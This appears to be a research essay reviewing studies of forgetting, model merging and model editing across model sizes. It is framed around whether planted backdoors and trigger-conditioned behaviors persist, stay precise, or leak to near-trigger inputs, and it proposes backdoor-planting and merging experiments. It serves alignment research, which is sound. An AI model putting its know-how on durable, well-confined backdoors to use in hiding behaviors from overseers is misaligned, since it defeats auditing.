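A model's answers can change a lot even when its average accuracy barely does. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 general instructions. The model's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model just 67.2% of the time. The averages don't show how many answers went from right to wrong and were offset by others that went from wrong to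 right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, avoid this problem by comparing answers to each question before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong. They count answers that go from wrong to right separately, so these gains can't cancel the losses.

Some apparent losses are only lucky guesses that came out differently the second time. To correct for these, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The forgetting expected from chance alone is

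chance forgetting = (1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after)

They subtract this from the raw figure, with zero as the minimum. The most a model could forget is the share of answers it really knew at the start:

maximum forgetting = (k × a before − 1)/(k − 1)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Chance forgetting is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The model actually knew about 73% of the answers, so it forgot roughly 11% of what it knew.

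The formula may correct too little, because it assumes that the questions a model guessed on before training on the new task are no harder for it than average afterwards. If the model still had to guess on all of those questions, it would get 75% of them wrong instead of 30%, and chance forgetting would be 5%. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because smaller models guess more often.

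### Less forgetting in larger models

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows four kinds of training for which they had results for several sizes of Qwen2.5. Each cell gives forgetting as a percentage of all questions, after the correction for chance, and then in parentheses as a share of the maximum.

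| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, general model | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning, coding model | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Reasoning training on little data | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

In the first figures, larger models forgot less in three of the four rows. The exception is further pretraining on code, where forgetting rises up to 14 billion parameters and then falls. Larger models also knew more to begin with, and forgetting as a share of what they could lose falls with size in every row. If all the questions had four options, the possible weakness in the chance correction would explain at most about one point of the 1.8-point difference between the smallest and largest models in the first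 row.

A more serious limitation is that the developers of these released models may have used different learning rates or data for different sizes, so the table does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

There are also some exceptions to the trend in the totals. In the group of benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues call "knowledge", forgetting after instruction tuning of the general model was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters and 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% at the larger sizes. As a share of the maximum, it rose from 14% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest. Questions about sports and films also show no clear improvement with size.

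Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of heavy reasoning training that starts from an instruction-tuned model. Forgetting was 17.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning about code and 14.9% in the 14-billion-parameter version. It was 28.8% in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and 1.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model that had barely changed. Training on a mixture of subjects seemed to cause less forgetting than training on one.

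Some of this forgetting is a failure to limit the new behavior to the tasks it was meant for. The models trained to reason about code often put their answers to ordinary questions inside Python programs, where the scoring could miss them. A model with further pretraining on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue writing code. When the prompt included examples of the expected answer format, much of the apparent forgetting in such models disappeared. Larger models might have scored better partly because they were less prone to this error, which would be a gain in precision. Harmon and colleagues don't report how often it happened at each size.

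### Whether larger models had more to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend in an earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task they measured how far the model's scores had fallen as a share of its original score, then averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average loss rose steadily from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

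Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started higher, while all the models finished at about the same level. Dividing the drop by the original score doesn't fully correct for this, because MMLU questions have four options. Random guessing scores about 25%, and forgetting shouldn't push a model much below that.

The maximum-forgetting formula allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the results of applying it to scores from before the first task and after the last, for MMLU and the reading test RACE, which both have four answer options per question.

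| Size | MMLU score | Share of real knowledge lost | RACE score | Share of real ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 100% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 100% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 100% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 92% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 66% |

The trend disappears on MMLU and reverses on RACE. The MMLU result is weak evidence about size, because the smallest model started only two points above guessing. RACE is more informative, and the largest model kept the most on it. These are net losses, since average scores don't show individual answers. Luo and colleagues also found more forgetting in larger models on a set of reasoning tests, which are harder to correct for guessing because they have different numbers of options. Still, the objection that larger models had more to lose seems right for at least two of the three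 kinds of test.

It works less well against a newer experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). Riemer, Miehling and colleagues modeled their tasks on those of Luo and colleagues but trained Qwen2.5 chat models with LoRA adapters, using 1,000 examples per task. They measured general ability as the average of six benchmarks and repeated each run with seven random seeds. The last column shows the loss of general ability when they added a penalty for departing from the original model.

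| Size | Score before | Points lost | Share of score lost | Points lost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 1.8 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 0.1 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 1.0 |
| 14B | 68.3 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.0 |

After training, the largest model scored 47.4, slightly worse than the smallest model had scored before training. Guessing would score roughly 21 to 25 on these benchmarks, depending on which version of TruthfulQA is included. Subtracting that from the scores weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. The smallest model lost about 34% to 40% of its score above guessing, and the largest lost about 44% to 48%.

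### How training settings affect the comparison

The penalty that Riemer and colleagues used changes the quantity that training minimizes to

loss on the new task + β × divergence from the original model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. With β at 0.01, forgetting nearly vanished at every size, but the average improvement on the new tasks fell from 2.5 points to 1.8. Using a tenth of that penalty and adding one passage of ordinary web text for each training example preserved the full improvement. Forgetting was then 1.3 points in the smallest model and 5.3 in the largest. Larger models still forgot more, but most of the gap was gone.

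Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate and other settings in trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, and these settings may have been too aggressive for the larger models. Such choices can greatly affect forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, comparing two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). With the gentler combination, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on general abilities. The 9.27-point gain is not far short of the 11.6-point difference in forgetting between Riemer and colleagues' smallest and largest models.

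Adapter size may also affect forgetting. Kalajdzievski trained adapters of rank 8 to 256 and found that forgetting grew as a power law, plus a constant, in both the number of trained parameters and the number of updates. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show the effect of model size. But they suggest a problem with comparing models at a fixed adapter rank, because larger models then have more trained parameters. The adapters that Riemer and colleagues used had about 7 million parameters in the smallest model and 39 million in the largest, which might have increased forgetting in the largest model.

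Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting was how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's outputs on encyclopedia text. It followed the loss on the new task closely:

forgetting ≈ c − s × loss on the new task

Here c and s are positive constants for a given dataset. The line explained 94.5% of the variation on one dataset and 97.4% on the other. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters, because models that learn the new task equally well forget about the same amount. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the line holds only while the learning rate and batch size stay the same. By changing those settings, they reached nearly the same performance on the new task with far less forgetting.

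The fairest comparison would therefore give each model size its own best settings. *RL's Razor* (2025) comes close, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on science questions. For each size, it plots the best combinations of new-task accuracy and retained ability. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was the same at every size. This is good evidence against a large effect of model size in either direction, for this task and range of sizes.

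Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, also found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models on legal or medical data with the same settings, so their result is open to the same doubts about learning rates. They also define forgetting more broadly, to include changes in a model's default style and in how reliably it follows instructions. After legal training, their 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher than before on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, so a narrow change can look well contained in a large model if the tests leave out the abilities that declined.

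### The amount of new data

Size may matter more when there is a lot to learn. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between certain languages and then tested them on other combinations. Larger versions consistently forgot less, both for a specialized translation model (600 million parameters versus 200 million) and for Qwen2.5 (7 billion versus 500 million).

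Forgetting was mostly mild after training on 117,000 sentence pairs and much worse after training on 54 million. Those two datasets also differed in quality and in the languages they covered, so Liu and Niehues took samples of different sizes from the larger one. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, performance barely changed. Some forgetting appeared at 120,000, and it became severe at 1.2 million. They conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of new data is a main cause of forgetting, and that small models trained on large datasets are the most vulnerable.

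*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a small model pretrained on a huge amount of text may have little capacity left, so it has to overwrite old information to store anything new. Larger models pretrained on less text were easier to fine-tune. If this explanation is right, size should help less in narrow fine-tuning, because a few thousand short examples can hardly exhaust the capacity of a model with billions of parameters. That would fit the unchanged trade-off in *RL's Razor*, but it fits less well with the last row of Harmon and colleagues' table, where larger models forgot less even after reasoning training on little data. Capacity is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

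The translation experiments also produced an accidental trigger. Every example in the smaller dataset had English on one side, so a model could learn to respond to German input in English, even when asked to translate it into Czech. On language pairs absent from the training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced the right language 85.1% of the time before training and 22.1% afterwards. When Liu and Niehues wrote the instructions in the target language, in both training and testing, the figure after training was 82.0%.

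The model could apparently still write the other languages, since it scored well on translation from English, but it had learned an imprecise condition for choosing a language. This kind of imprecision matters for narrow fine-tuning, and a general test of Czech would have missed it. Liu and Niehues tested only one size of Llama, so they can't show whether a larger one would have learned a better condition.

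### Retaining knowledge and retaining a trigger

None of these studies tests whether a model still responds to a trigger after training on new tasks. Facts in a benchmark may have appeared many times and in many forms in the pretraining text, whereas a model may have learned to respond to a trigger from a few hundred nearly identical examples. A large model could easily remember the facts and forget how to respond to the trigger. It could also forget the facts and keep the response, since later training rarely includes the trigger.

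Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2026), in *Forget About It*, come closer to the question by measuring how well models retain tasks from earlier fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting as the drop from each earlier task's best accuracy at any stage to its accuracy at the end, averaged over those tasks. They also report how well the model initially learned each task, because a model that never learned a task would show no forgetting. Studies of backdoor persistence likewise need to report how well the model learned the backdoor initially.

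Kleiman and colleagues compare methods for reducing forgetting, such as averaging in earlier weights, and decline to attribute differences between model sizes to parameter count alone. In another of their experiments, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters lost nearly all its mathematical skill while learning law. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on law at a learning rate chosen for good retention, fell only from 74.8% to 71.2% on a mathematics test. The smaller model kept far more, but the two also differ in family, legal training data and training settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

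After further training, a model may still show a learned behavior on the right prompts but also start showing it on the wrong ones. Suppose a model shows a planted behavior on 95% of triggered prompts and 5% of near-trigger prompts, which gives a d′ of 3.3. If further training raises the near-trigger rate to 40% and leaves the triggered rate unchanged, d′ falls to 1.9, but a test that uses only triggered prompts shows no forgetting. If further training instead lowers the two rates to 50% and 0.05%, the behavior looks half forgotten on that test, although d′ is still 3.3.

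Harmon and colleagues' method of following individual answers would adapt well to this problem. Researchers could give a model the same triggered and near-trigger prompts before and after further training, then separately count the triggered prompts that stop producing the behavior and the near-trigger prompts that start producing it. They would need models of several sizes that start with similar hit and leak rates, and they would need to train each size at several learning rates.

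## Whether separately learned behaviors remain separable in the weights

To test whether two behaviors interfere with each other, researchers can fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each, instead of training one model on both in sequence. They then add both sets of weight changes to the original model and check whether the result still does what each copy learned. Harmon and colleagues found that this technique, called model merging, does not reliably prevent forgetting. But if both behaviors survive merging unchanged, they probably depend on the weights in fairly independent ways, and a behavior needs some of that independence to stay confined to its trigger.

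### Adding task vectors

A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_A for the weights after training on task A, the task vector is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. The simplest way to merge two fine-tuned models is

θ merged = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

where λ is a scaling factor. With λ at one half, the result is the average of the two models.

Suppose task A is summarizing articles and task B is judging whether a review is positive. One weight is 0.30 in the original model, 0.34 after training on summaries and 0.27 after training on reviews. Its entries in the two task vectors are +0.04 and −0.03, so with λ at 1 the merged weight is 0.31. The merged model has billions of weights like this one, with values that neither fine-tuned model had.

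### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a formal condition for the addition to work cleanly. Let D_A and D_B be the inputs that belong to each task, with no overlap, and let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ. The model satisfies weight disentanglement if, for a range of scaling factors α and β,

f(x; θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B) =  
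f(x; θ₀ + ατ_A) when x is in D_A  
f(x; θ₀ + βτ_B) when x is in D_B  
f(x; θ₀) for every other x

In other words, each task vector changes the model only on its own task's inputs. If D_A contains exactly the inputs with a certain trigger, the last line rules out leaks on both ordinary and near-trigger inputs. But the condition doesn't require any hits, so a task vector that changes nothing also satisfies it.

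Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this condition by counting how often adding τ_B changes the model's answers on task A's inputs, and how often adding τ_A changes its answers on task B's. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, these changes were rare close to the original weights and more common when the scaling factors exceeded 1. An untrained network did not meet the condition, so pretraining seems to create this property.

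This measure does not test the last line of the definition, because it uses only inputs from the two tasks. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse et al., 2025) uses a similar measure for language models, choosing the scaling factors that keep the merged model's outputs closest to each fine-tuned model's outputs on that model's task. It also omits inputs from outside those tasks, where most leaks would occur.

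### Merging at different model sizes

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of merging and model size, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, on Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights of a copy of each model on each of eight kinds of task, such as summarization and answering questions, then merged two, four, six or eight of the copies. They did this for the plain pretrained models and for versions with instruction tuning, which is training to follow instructions on many tasks.

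The table shows their results for simple addition. On the trained ("held-in") tasks, a score of 1 means that the merged model did as well as the separately fine-tuned models. On new ("held-out") tasks, 1 means that it did as well as the model before fine-tuning. (The paper's text attributes some of the 1B figures to the 8B models.)

| Size | Plain, held-in: 2 merged | Plain, held-in: 8 merged | Instruction-tuned, held-in: 2 merged | Instruction-tuned, held-in: 8 merged | Plain, held-out: 8 merged | Instruction-tuned, held-out: 8 merged |
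|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 8B | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 24B | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 64B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.35 | 1.09 |

Larger models kept more of what the separate models had learned, but instruction tuning mattered more than size. With eight models merged, the instruction-tuned 1B model scored 0.86 and the plain 64B model scored 0.67. The size trend also depends somewhat on the merging method. When Yadav and colleagues averaged eight instruction-tuned models instead, the scores from smallest to largest were 0.83, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.93.

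They suspect that instruction tuning disentangles the weights further. A simpler explanation is that an instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks, so it would score well even if merging erased most of what fine-tuning added. Larger models also start out more capable, which could explain part of the size trend.

*DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures needed to correct for this in two CLIP models. Merging models fine-tuned on eight image tasks by simple addition preserved 78.0% of the separate models' accuracy for the smaller model and 89.3% for the larger. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 47.3% and 65.1%. Counting only the improvement from fine-tuning, the smaller model kept about 54% and the larger about 66%. The larger model therefore still had an advantage, though it also divides images into smaller patches, which may have helped.

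The held-out scores do not fit well with weight disentanglement. If each task vector changed the model only on its own task's inputs, every held-out score would be exactly 1. Most are higher, and the plain 64B model reached 1.35. This spread is useful when it improves the model on new tasks, but it would count as a leak if the trained behavior were harmful. Among the plain models, the largest had the least interference between its trained tasks and also the most spread to held-out tasks.

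A later study covers more models but says less about interference. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, combining up to nine fine-tuned models at a time. They found that the average prediction error across subjects follows

error = floor(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

where N is model size, k is the number of merged models and b is a small constant. With nine models merged, the error fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, but their definition of "easier" includes having a lower error after merging, and larger models have a lower error before merging too. The term A(N), which shows how much a merge gains from including more models, was flat or fell slightly with size. Five of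 the nine subjects were also branches of mathematics, which probably conflict less than unrelated tasks would.

### Nearly perpendicular task vectors

Task vectors for different tasks are often nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that they serve separate functions, because almost any two changes to a large model will be nearly perpendicular whatever they do. The angle between two vectors is usually measured by its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is about 0.00003 for a model with a billion weights.

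By this standard, some "nearly perpendicular" task vectors overlap a lot. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports cosines of 0.08 and 0.04 between pairs of adapters for models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These are more than a thousand times the value expected by chance if the changes were spread evenly over all the weights.

Two tasks' weight changes can also have a low overall cosine but overlap in the directions that matter most. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) measured this overlap for eight image tasks, using the 16 input directions along which fine-tuning on each task had changed each layer most. The average overlap between tasks was 17.9%, whereas two unrelated sets of 16 directions would overlap by about 2% in a layer with 768 inputs.

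Task vectors can interfere even when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model's output is (w₁ + w₂)x. Training on task A raises w₁ by 1, and training on task B lowers w₂ by 1. The task vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) are perpendicular, but adding both to the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the merged model has neither behavior.

Overlap does not prove interference either, since two tasks may need the same change. Xia removed the part of each task vector that lay in the other tasks' main directions. On the image tasks, the merged model then reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for simple addition. On the language model RoBERTa-large, the method did worse than simple addition, although the overlap was similar, at 14.2%. The only reliable test is therefore to add one task vector and check whether the model's behavior on the other task changes.

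Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* that superposition makes tasks hard to separate. If task vectors reuse overlapping feature directions, splitting the vectors into perpendicular parts can't fully separate the tasks. They instead split each vector into a few features from a much larger set, which improved merges of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This result fits their explanation, but the method may work for other reasons. If superposition is the cause and wider networks have less of it, larger models should merge more cleanly, as they seem to.

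### Unequal lengths and long fine-tuning

Merging often fails when one task vector is much longer than the others. Yoshida and colleagues gave one of the eight image tasks a tenfold higher learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Simply adding the vectors then preserved 71.8% of the separate models' accuracy in the smaller CLIP model, down from 78.0%, and 84.2% in the larger one, down from 89.3%. Shortening the long vector and briefly retraining that task's model to match its earlier outputs brought the smaller CLIP model's figure back up to 78.2%.

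Their explanation is geometric. If two vectors are perpendicular and one is six times as long, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the longer vector and only 0.16 with the shorter, so the merged model mostly follows the longer one. But the sum still contains all of the shorter vector. If each vector acted only on its own inputs, a long vector for one task wouldn't disturb the other seven. Some of the loss may come from the shared scaling factor, which has to suit the longest vector and may be too small for the rest. Any loss beyond that would mean that the vectors affect the same behavior despite being roughly perpendicular.

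Long fine-tuning causes trouble for a related reason. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, treats task vectors as approximate gradients. After a single update on all of task A's data with learning rate η,

τ_A = −η∇L_A(θ₀)

where ∇L_A is the gradient of the model's error on that task. Adding τ_A and τ_B then gives exactly the first update of training on both tasks together. With more updates the equality breaks down, because each copy computes its gradients at weights that the other copy never reaches. Crisostomi concludes that a model can be proficient at a task without being easy to merge. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise note that merging works better after a few training steps at a low learning rate.

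This complicates comparisons between model sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had mastered the insecure-code task long before its training ended. If larger models generally learn faster, giving every size the same number of updates would lengthen the larger models' task vectors without improving their performance. It would be fairer to stop training each model when it reaches the same level of skill.

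### Harmful fine-tunes and shared weights

Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights within overlapping subspaces. If so, harmful behaviors might not be separable, even though merging seems to show that ordinary tasks are.

The overlap could also be a feature of fine-tuning in general. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) examined over 1,200 models, including 500 Mistral-7B adapters, and found that models trained on very different tasks also share a few main directions in their weights. So it matters whether two harmful fine-tunes overlap more than a harmful one and a harmless one do.

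Tests of behavior give better evidence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Removing a small set of weights, chosen using one of these subjects, often reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on another. The narrow bad advice and the models' ordinary abilities largely did not depend on those weights.

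Zhou and Rodolà averaged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. With equal weights, the mixtures' rates of broad misalignment were 95% and 92% of the average of the two original adapters' rates. Mixing a harmful adapter with a harmless one left at most 1% of the harmful adapter's broad misalignment. The financial adapters keep more of their effect when diluted than the medical ones do, so they may have contributed more than half of the misalignment in the harmful mixtures. Still, the results suggest that the two harmful adapters shift general answers in the same direction.

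Adding harmful adapters doesn't simply add their effects, though. When Nadaf added four, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 115.6 nats, less than it rose with three of the four individually. Training on the four harmful datasets together raised it by 128.2 nats, but training on four harmless datasets raised it by 115.2. Most of the rise therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, so we can learn little from this measure about how malicious behaviors combine.

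Broad misalignment violates weight disentanglement by definition, because training on one subject changes answers about others. The narrow behavior may be more separable. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted harmful adapters with harmless ones, broad misalignment faded first. In the Qwen model trained on medical advice, a mixture that was 40% harmless adapter retained 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Someone who merged a harmful adapter into a harmless model and then tested it only on general questions could easily miss the bad advice.

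This difference doesn't prove that the two behaviors use different weights. Suppose dilution weakens the push toward a bad answer by one standard deviation on every question. A rate of 90% on medical questions would fall to 61%, while a rate of 20% on general questions would fall to 3%. The narrow behavior would keep about two thirds of its original rate and the broad one about a sixth, even though d′ would stay the same.

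### Merging and trigger precision

A clean merge shows that a model can hold two behaviors without one disturbing the other on typical inputs. This is encouraging for precise triggers, and larger models seem to merge more cleanly. But summarizing an article and judging a review are very different tasks, whereas a trigger and a near miss may differ by one word. A merged model could still do both tasks well and yet respond to every near miss.

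A poor merge is also weak evidence of an imprecise trigger. Yoshida and colleagues trained models to be less confident in their answers, which cut the accuracy preserved after merging by simple addition from 78.0% to 58.3% in the smaller CLIP model. The separate models were almost as accurate as before, so we can infer little from the poor merge about how well each had learned its own task.

A more relevant experiment would be to plant a different backdoor in each of two copies of a model, merge the copies by averaging their weights, and measure how often each backdoor fires on its trigger and on similar inputs before and after the merge, at several model sizes. Both rates are needed because averaging weakens each behavior, which could by itself make the backdoors fire less often on similar inputs.

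Some behaviors may also be impossible to produce by merging. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. They trained one adapter to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks together. The third could name a secret word that the other model was hiding 23.7% of the time, without having been trained to do so. The single-task adapters succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of the two succeeded between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best weighted sum of the two single-task vectors accounted for only 37% of the jointly trained vector's squared length.

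Adding a task vector trained on one trigger word to a task vector trained on another would probably produce a model that responds to either word alone instead of requiring both.

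## Whether edits to larger models stay local

Model editing changes a model much less than merging, which adds a whole task's worth of weight changes. An edit should replace one fact and leave everything else alone. For example, it might make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Such an edit resembles a very small conditional behavior triggered by its subject, here the Space Needle, and researchers can calculate part of its leakage in advance.

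### Success, transfer and locality

Researchers test an edit in three ways. They check that the model states the edited fact, for example by completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". They also check that the change transfers to paraphrases and, more ambitiously, to implications, such as the Space Needle being in France. Finally, they check that the edit is local, meaning that unrelated outputs stay the same and the model still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

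A locality score depends heavily on which other facts the test includes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on one new fact at a time. Accuracy on randomly chosen other facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They then built a harder benchmark, CounterFact, which includes neighbors, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is correct. A neighbor passes if the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The same kind of fine-tuning cut the share of neighbors that passed from 78.1% to 40.4%. In a test of a trigger, the random facts correspond to ordinary inputs and the neighbors to near-trigger inputs.

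### How ROME changes a fact

Meng and colleagues proposed a more careful method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first used activation patching to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, and found that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of one such block as a memory that maps a key vector k, representing the subject, to a value vector Wk, which carries facts about the subject. The edit takes three steps.

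1. Find the subject's key, k\*. The method runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the block's inner activations at the last token.
2. Find the new value, v\*. The method searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

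Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)′, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*′C⁻¹k\*)

Here ′ is the transpose, and C is the covariance of the keys across a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

### How much of an edit reaches other inputs

For another input with key k, the block's output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = p(v\* − Wk\*), where p = (k\*′C⁻¹k) / (k\*′C⁻¹k\*)

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Knowledge in Superposition* and extended it to many edits. The number p is the share of the edit that reaches the other input. It equals 1 for the edited key itself, and when p is 0.10, 10% of the change reaches the other input. Whether this changes the answer depends on the later layers and on how strongly the model's output favored the old answer.

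Ordinary fine-tuning affects other keys in much the same way. One gradient step on W for the key k\* changes the output for k by (k\*′k)/(k\*′k\*) times as much as the output for k\*, which is the same formula without C⁻¹. The C⁻¹ correction gives less weight to directions that many keys have in common. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the keys for different facts were mostly close to perpendicular with this correction, but showed no such tendency without it. This may partly explain why fine-tuning damaged so many neighbors.

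The formula also suggests that edits could stay more local in wider networks. Random directions typically overlap by about 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192, so an unrelated input would receive about 3% of an edit's change in the narrower network and 1% in the wider one.

The difference matters more after many edits. If n edits of similar size each push an unrelated fact in a random direction, the total push is about √(n/d) times the size of one edit, where d is the number of dimensions. After 1,000 edits, this factor is 0.99 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.35 with 8,192. Hu and colleagues describe the interference as growing in proportion to n, which would happen if the pushes all pointed the same way. When they repeatedly used ROME to edit GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them.

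### Why related facts overlap

A model's representations of related facts don't point in random directions. A model that represents two Russian poets similarly can apply what it learns about one to the other, and a better model might do this more. Extra dimensions leave more room to separate two subjects, but the model will use that room only if training favors separating them.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p between 128 facts in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the overlaps generally became more concentrated around zero as model size increased. They measured this concentration with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near the center and a few lie far out. Kurtosis doesn't measure leakage directly, because halving every overlap would leave it unchanged.

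The table shows how much of an edit to the first subject in each pair would reach the second subject in the model's first layer. An upper limit means the pair was not among the 20 highest overlaps for that model.

| Edited subject → other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1 → Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
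| Nikolay Nekrasov → Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5 → Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000 → Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

GPT-J, the largest of the four, separates two versions of Internet Explorer but treats Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 as identical. Hu and colleagues attribute the high overlaps to closely related knowledge. The names' endings seem a better explanation, because the researchers read each key at the name's last token. GPT-J runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so its first feed-forward block processes that token before attention has added any context. Names that end in the same token, as "8.1" and "10.1" presumably do, therefore have identical keys, and the jump to 1.00 probably reflects GPT-J's design rather than its size. In addition,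 ROME edits middle layers, where earlier layers have already done some of the processing needed to identify the subject.

### Locality in two models

Meng and colleagues tested four editing methods on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Among them, MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move. The table shows success on paraphrases, in percent, and how many points the neighbor score fell below the unedited model's.

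| Method | GPT-2 XL (1.5B): paraphrases | GPT-2 XL: neighbor loss | GPT-J (6B): paraphrases | GPT-J: neighbor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.9 | 37.7 | 96.6 | 72.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 48.7 | 7.8 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
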